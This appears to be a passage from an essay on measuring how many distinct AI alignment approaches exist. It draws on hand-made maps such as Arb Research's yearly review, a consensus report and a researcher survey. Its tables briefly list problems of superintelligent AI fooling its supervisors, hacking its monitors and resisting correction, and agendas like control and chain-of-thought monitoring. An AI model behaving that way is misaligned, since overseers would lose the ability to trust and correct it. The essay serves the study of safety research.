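Even a perfect count would measure breadth rather than saturation, because the method counts each sample separately. If the samples from two years each contained 7,000 distinct phrases, the measure would be the same whether the second year repeated all of the first year's phrases or none of them. To detect saturation, an analyst would have to list every earlier phrase and calculate what share of the phrases in each new sample is missing from the list. *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) describes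 another indicator, which predicts when the growth of a field's title vocabulary will level off. Like the Heaps' law curves discussed earlier, such a forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape.

### Whether topics can stand in for approaches

Most of these groups are much broader than a single approach. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to cluster AI papers and found that preference alignment had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Those papers might contain dozens of different training procedures or many variations on one. In Silva's scheme, debate and recursive reward modelling would probably both fall under scalable oversight, which has 113 papers. Researchers could therefore produce new approaches for years without adding a topic.

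Clusters can also cut across approaches. Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in one cluster don't necessarily share a method or a research agenda. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), software sorted 692 abstracts on bias in AI into four clusters, which mostly followed the area of application, such as health care. Papers on graph-based methods were scattered across all four, with no more than 47% in any one. A new way of aligning models could likewise be scattered among papers on chatbots, robots and coding assistants without forming its own cluster.

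Wording is an unreliable guide to individual proposals too. A paper proposing debate and one arguing that it can't work would probably have similar embeddings, because they discuss the same things. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach that followed the ELK contest, took most of its name from an established engineering technique, so a program could easily have placed it near older work. An old idea can also look new when it is described in new words, as with inverse reinforcement learning.

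The choice of papers can matter as much as the method. Silva compared the two recent conference studies by matching papers that appeared in both. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's model classed only 27% as safety and put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Silva deliberately used a narrower definition, and says that readers who prefer a broader one can add the reliability papers. Adding them would change the number of papers, and probably also the topics and how quickly new topics appear.

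Keywords can also miss new approaches because people choose them from existing literature. Roytburg and Miller drew their 114 safety keywords from surveys of the field, and their language model processed only papers that matched a safety or ethics keyword. Toner and Acharya searched for "scalable supervision" but not "scalable oversight", the more common name for the same problem. They left out "distributional shift" because too many unrelated papers use it. A search for "alignment" for a 2025 review of the field returned unrelated papers on sequence indexing, which had to be removed.

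The same team tried automated clustering before sorting the research by hand, and Shallow Review's *Methodology* reports that the result "wasn't very good". It doesn't explain what went wrong, and the team was still considering more specialised methods, so this is weak evidence against clustering in general. But their judgment carries some weight because they knew the literature well and had good reason to want the software to work.

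A test on past data would show whether such a map can detect new approaches. Someone could build a map from papers published through the end of 2021, then list by hand approaches that appeared later, including mechanistic anomaly detection and inoculation prompting. The test would measure whether the papers introducing these approaches were further from earlier work than ordinary papers from the same months. SPECTER would be a suitable embedding model because it dates from 2020 and could not have learned from any of these papers. If the papers introducing new approaches were no further from earlier work than the ordinary papers, a fall in the average distance would not be evidence that the field was running out of approaches.

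## Hand-made maps of the field and the judgement of researchers

People who read papers can recognise an old method under a new name, which software often misses. The best-known map of AI safety research was sorted by hand for this reason, after automated clustering gave disappointing results. But a hand-made map depends on how long its makers searched and where they looked.

### A yearly list of research agendas

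Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a yearly series. It covers public technical work done in the year to the end of November 2025 that aims to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It leaves out policy, misuse and most unpublished work. The team calls the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

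The review's unit is the research agenda, "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations". An agenda can contain one approach or dozens, and its papers may share methods, aims or leaders. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the parts of a neural network that together carry out a computation. Others, such as "iterative alignment", have no leader. Iterative alignment is the everyday practice of adjusting models by training them on judgements of their output, and it occupies more than 500 full-time staff across the industry.

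The 2025 list has 74 agendas, not counting its entries on whole companies. It added sections on multi-agent systems, better training data, character training (giving a model a stable and desirable personality) and written specifications of how a model should behave. It also has a "graveyard" for inactive work, which includes half of Meta's research lab FAIR. No 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026, though one covering the year to November would not be due yet. The team has considered replacing the yearly edition with a continuously updated list.

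Every agenda on the 2025 list has at least two papers or posts. If we treat agendas as species, there are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of sample coverage is 100%. The estimate is this high because an agenda is defined as something that spans several papers. An approach that one person posted once either ends up in a broad category such as "other interpretability" or does not appear.

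### Why more links need not mean more ideas

Shallow Review linked to about 200 papers, posts and other items in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. It gives two reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

The 2025 edition took much more effort than the 2023 one. Gavin, who wrote the 2023 edition without funding, included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for an updated version. For 2025, a team used software to help collect about 3,300 candidate links from sources that included every Alignment Forum post and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They then asked 10 friends to review the draft and 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best.

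The team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would become 288 in two years, so most of the remaining 500 or so probably came from searching harder or more widely.

A larger search can make a field look inventive even when nothing in it is new. Suppose the same 130 approaches exist in all three years. Thirty are common, with 3% of the papers each, and 100 are rare, with 0.1% each. A random sample of 200 papers would include about 48 approaches, a sample of 300 would include about 56, and a sample of 800 would include about 85. Someone comparing the first and last samples would wrongly count about 37 approaches as new.

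An equal-effort comparison would remove this effect. The simplest version takes 200 random papers from each year and counts the approaches under one matching rule. In the example, this gives 48 approaches every year. For the real review, taking a random 200 of the 800 links would not be enough, because a random sample from a wide search differs from the 200 items that one person happened to know about.

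It would be better to rerun the 2025 search on documents from 2023, with the same filters and the same number of hours per entry. This is feasible because the team has published its code and the older documents are still online. The people sorting the documents should not see the dates. The search terms would also need checking, since terms based on 2025 vocabulary would find early examples of today's agendas more easily than examples of abandoned ones.

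Searching with software can also add items that do not exist. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, commented on the 2025 review that three titles listed as its work were invented, although their links led to real work under other names. A fourth title, supposedly a critique of the company's work, had a placeholder instead of a link. AE Studio suspected that a language model had made the titles up. Invented items would usually be singletons in a count of approaches, so even a few could noticeably lower the estimate of coverage.

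### How many agendas are new

Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had almost no common knowledge of what researchers had abandoned or renamed. Some of this can be worked out from the yearly reviews. Comparing the 2023 and 2025 lists shows which agendas were added in 2024 or 2025, except any that were added in 2024 and no longer listed in 2025.

Twelve of the 74 agendas are about testing models, which is not in itself a way of aligning them. The table sorts the other 62 by how their short descriptions compare with the 2023 entries.

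| Relation to the 2023 list | Agendas | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same or nearly the same name | 9 | Natural abstractions |
| Renamed or merged | 15 | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Split from a broader entry | 12 | Debate |
| Older work that the 2023 list omitted or barely mentioned | 8 | Data filtering |
| Studies a phenomenon or organises research | 4 | Emergent misalignment |
| No clear predecessor | 14 | Inoculation prompting |

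Much of the change in the list is relabelling. Only nine of the 62 agendas kept their names, which makes 85% of the list look new. In 2023 the review listed "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant having models reason in readable English and checking that reasoning. By 2025 it called this chain-of-thought monitoring. "Social-instinct AGI", the researcher Steve Byrnes's programme for building AI with something like human social instincts, became "brainlike-AGI safety". Two separate plans for mathematically verifying what an AI system may do became one agenda, "guaranteed-safe AI", whose description reuses phrases from both older entries.

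The eight older agendas include removing harmful material from training data and "unlearning" (erasing particular knowledge from a trained model). Researchers worked on both before 2023, but Gavin had not looked for academics who didn't call their work alignment. Tiling agents, a theory of how an AI system could build successors that keep its goals, is about a decade older than the first review. A revived idea like this looks new to anyone who has only the previous list.

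If the 14 agendas without a clear predecessor are all new approaches, the novelty rate over the two years is 14 out of 62, or 23%. A generous count would add the eight older agendas and the four that study a phenomenon or organise research, which gives 26 out of 62 (42%). A strict count would include only specific procedures that resemble nothing on the earlier list. Three agendas seem to qualify:

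- inoculation prompting
- training a model to predict what tools for examining its internal workings would find
- influencing a model through the stories about AI in its training data

That gives 5%. The other 11 are harder to call new. For example, "Scientist AI", a powerful system that models the world without pursuing goals, resembles older proposals for AI that only answers questions.

The range from 5% to 42% reflects different matching rules rather than sampling error. Even under a single rule, a second person sorting the same descriptions would probably classify several agendas differently, since most descriptions are only one or two sentences long. Some of the 14 may also have existed in 2023 without Gavin hearing of them, so the middle figure of 23% is probably too high for agendas. Without a comparable figure for an earlier period, we can't tell from this one whether novelty is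 rising or falling.

The rate for approaches could be very different. A new approach inside an established agenda, such as the "prover-estimator" version of debate that researchers proposed in 2025, doesn't count here. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach that followed the ELK contest, no longer has its own agenda. The 2025 review mentions it as a use for heuristic explanations. Under "black-box" methods, the review also lists a paper that tested it, although the detectors use a model's internal activity.

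### Comparing two maps

If two teams map the field independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of one map, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control and, as a new addition, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse.

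These divisions are too broad to compare with Arb Research's 2025 review. The subsection on design and implementation alone could hold dozens of the review's agendas. But the executive summary and the note for policymakers name at least 11 specific kinds of work, leaving out tests, policies and general aims. These can be compared with the review's 62 agendas by counting two items as a match if both describe the same kind of technical work on an AI system.

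| Work named in the consensus | Matching agenda in the 2025 review |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Data filtering |
| Unlearning that resists tampering | Unlearning |
| Preventing sycophancy | Character training |
| Defending agents against prompt injection | Safeguards |
| Monitoring running agents and intervening | Control |
| Monitoring groups of agents | Tools for aligning multiple AIs |
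| Checking AI systems that oversee other AI systems | Supervising AIs improving AIs |
| Confining agents to sandboxes | None |
| Identifying and authenticating agents | None |
| Watermarking AI output | None |
| Tracing where harmful models came from | None |

Seven of the 11 match. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, is 62 × 11 / 7, or about 97 agendas. If the 11 were a random sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 70 to 200. An eighth match is doubtful. Guaranteed-safe AI includes a "secure container" that lets only provably safe actions through, and if that counts as a sandbox, the estimate falls to 85.

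Sources shared by both maps lower the estimate because they put the same items on both lists. These two maps are clearly connected. The 2025 review lists the Singapore Consensus, which first appeared that year, among related maps. It also thanks Stephen Casper, along with Mary Phuong and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who both contributed to the 2026 consensus. If two of the seven matching items are in the consensus only because its contributors and Arb Research had read the same work, removing those two items would leave the consensus with nine items and five matches, and raise the estimate to 112.

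Differences in scope push the estimate up. Watermarks, agent identities and records of where models came from all help people keep track of AI in society, a topic the 2025 review mostly leaves out. Without these three, seven of eight items match and the estimate is 71, only nine more than the review lists. Most of the apparently missing agendas are therefore ones that Arb Research had chosen not to cover. To produce a useful estimate, two teams would have to agree on the scope and the matching rule, then search without sharing sources or reviewers.

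### Problems with few agendas

The team also arranged its agendas in a grid. The rows are 13 problems from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published in 2023. For each agenda, the team guessed which of these problems it would help with if it succeeded. An agenda can count towards several problems, so the 13 rows contain 128 entries in total. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the count for each row, including these:

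| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Systems pursuing a goal have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
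| Preventing catastrophe may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

The three fullest rows hold 79 of the 128 entries, or 62%. A funder could reasonably look first at the rows with fewer entries, but a low count can have several causes. One row is empty because the review's writers had judged that problem largely outside their scope in 2024.

The number of entries in the row on accepting correction depends on what counts as helping. The 2023 review suggested that work on supervising advanced systems was arguably a practical way to pursue the same aim. The 2025 list has five agendas under "make AI solve it", most of which concern supervising or explaining AI systems. If the team had assigned all five to this row, the row would have up to 11 entries instead of six, even though no one had proposed a new approach.

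A full row is weak evidence of good coverage. The 24 agendas on specifying values might contain many independent approaches, or many variations that would fail for the same reason. They also address the problem only if they succeed, and the grid doesn't show how likely that is.

The website calls its list of problems "noncanonical" and says it represents one view of the field. A problem missing from the list has no row, so someone using only the grid could overlook both the problem and the approaches meant to solve it. For example, none of the 13 rows is specifically about failures that emerge when many AI systems interact, although the 2025 review has a section of six agendas on aligning multiple systems.

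### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

In early 2024, AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers to rate their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale. Respondents generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas strongly covered the space of plausible approaches (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

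Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. AE Studio's recruiting post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, said the form would take 10 to 15 minutes, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and many smaller groups, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. Academics who don't read LessWrong were unlikely to see the survey, and they are probably among the people most likely to know of approaches from other disciplines.

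With 125 respondents, random error on any percentage would be at most about 9 points. The way AE Studio found them is a larger source of uncertainty, because people who volunteer for a survey about the state of the field may be more dissatisfied with it than those who don't.

AE Studio also has a stake in the answer, because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches, and Berg and colleagues wrote that the result supports such work. They acknowledged this interest and released the anonymised data and their analysis tool's code, so others can check their reading of the answers. The wording of the statements may have worked against the company's interest. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the one about progress was positive ("I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment"). If the statement about coverage was also positive, disagreement with it is somewhat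 more convincing.

It is less clear what respondents were disagreeing with. Some may have meant that researchers had not yet thought of many promising approaches, and others that too few people were working on known ones. Only the first view would be a reason to search for new approaches, while the second would be a reason to fund existing ones. Respondents also rated research directions using the categories of the 2023 Shallow review, which could have led them to judge coverage by the gaps in that list.

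More than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. This is closer to a practical recommendation, because bringing in other disciplines changes how the field generates approaches. But someone might also agree because they want economists or psychologists to improve existing methods.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports answers from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. Each could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents might have thought that technical research already had enough money, or that governments were the more urgent problem, so we can't use the result to update the 2024 finding about coverage. One critic estimated that the people invited represented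 perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

### Whether experts can judge what they have not thought of

Researchers can't list approaches that they have never conceived of, as Stanford argued about scientific theories, but they can have indirect evidence that such approaches exist. A researcher who is regularly surprised by good new proposals has more reason to expect others than one who keeps meeting the same few ideas. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the field's active agendas had changed completely in five years. A claim in 2018 that the space was fully covered would therefore probably have been wrong, although some of the change may have been renaming.

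Experts are more convincing when they say that coverage is poor than when they say it is good. Researchers who think it is poor may know of particular ideas that nobody has pursued, and they can be asked to name them, while those who think it is good may have failed to imagine what is missing.

The 2024 survey partly tested how well researchers know their own field. Respondents accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues would consider promising, but misjudged their colleagues' views on how soon human-level AI would arrive and on whether safety research was compatible with making AI more capable. Judging how many approaches remain unproposed is presumably harder, because researchers cannot learn the answer by asking colleagues, as they could have done with these views.

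Forecasts would be a more relevant test of researchers' judgement. Before the next edition of a map appears, researchers could predict how many of its agendas will match nothing on the previous list, using a written rule for what counts as a match. Those who predicted well several times would earn some trust in their judgement about the near future, but not about approaches that would take decades to find.

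A survey could ask for ideas as well as opinions. For example, 125 researchers could each privately describe one approach that, to their knowledge, nobody has proposed. If 85 of the answers appeared only once, estimated coverage would be 32%, which would suggest a large stock of unpublished ideas. If just three did, coverage would be about 98%, and the researchers would mostly be thinking of the same few gaps. In either case, someone would have to check the answers against the literature.
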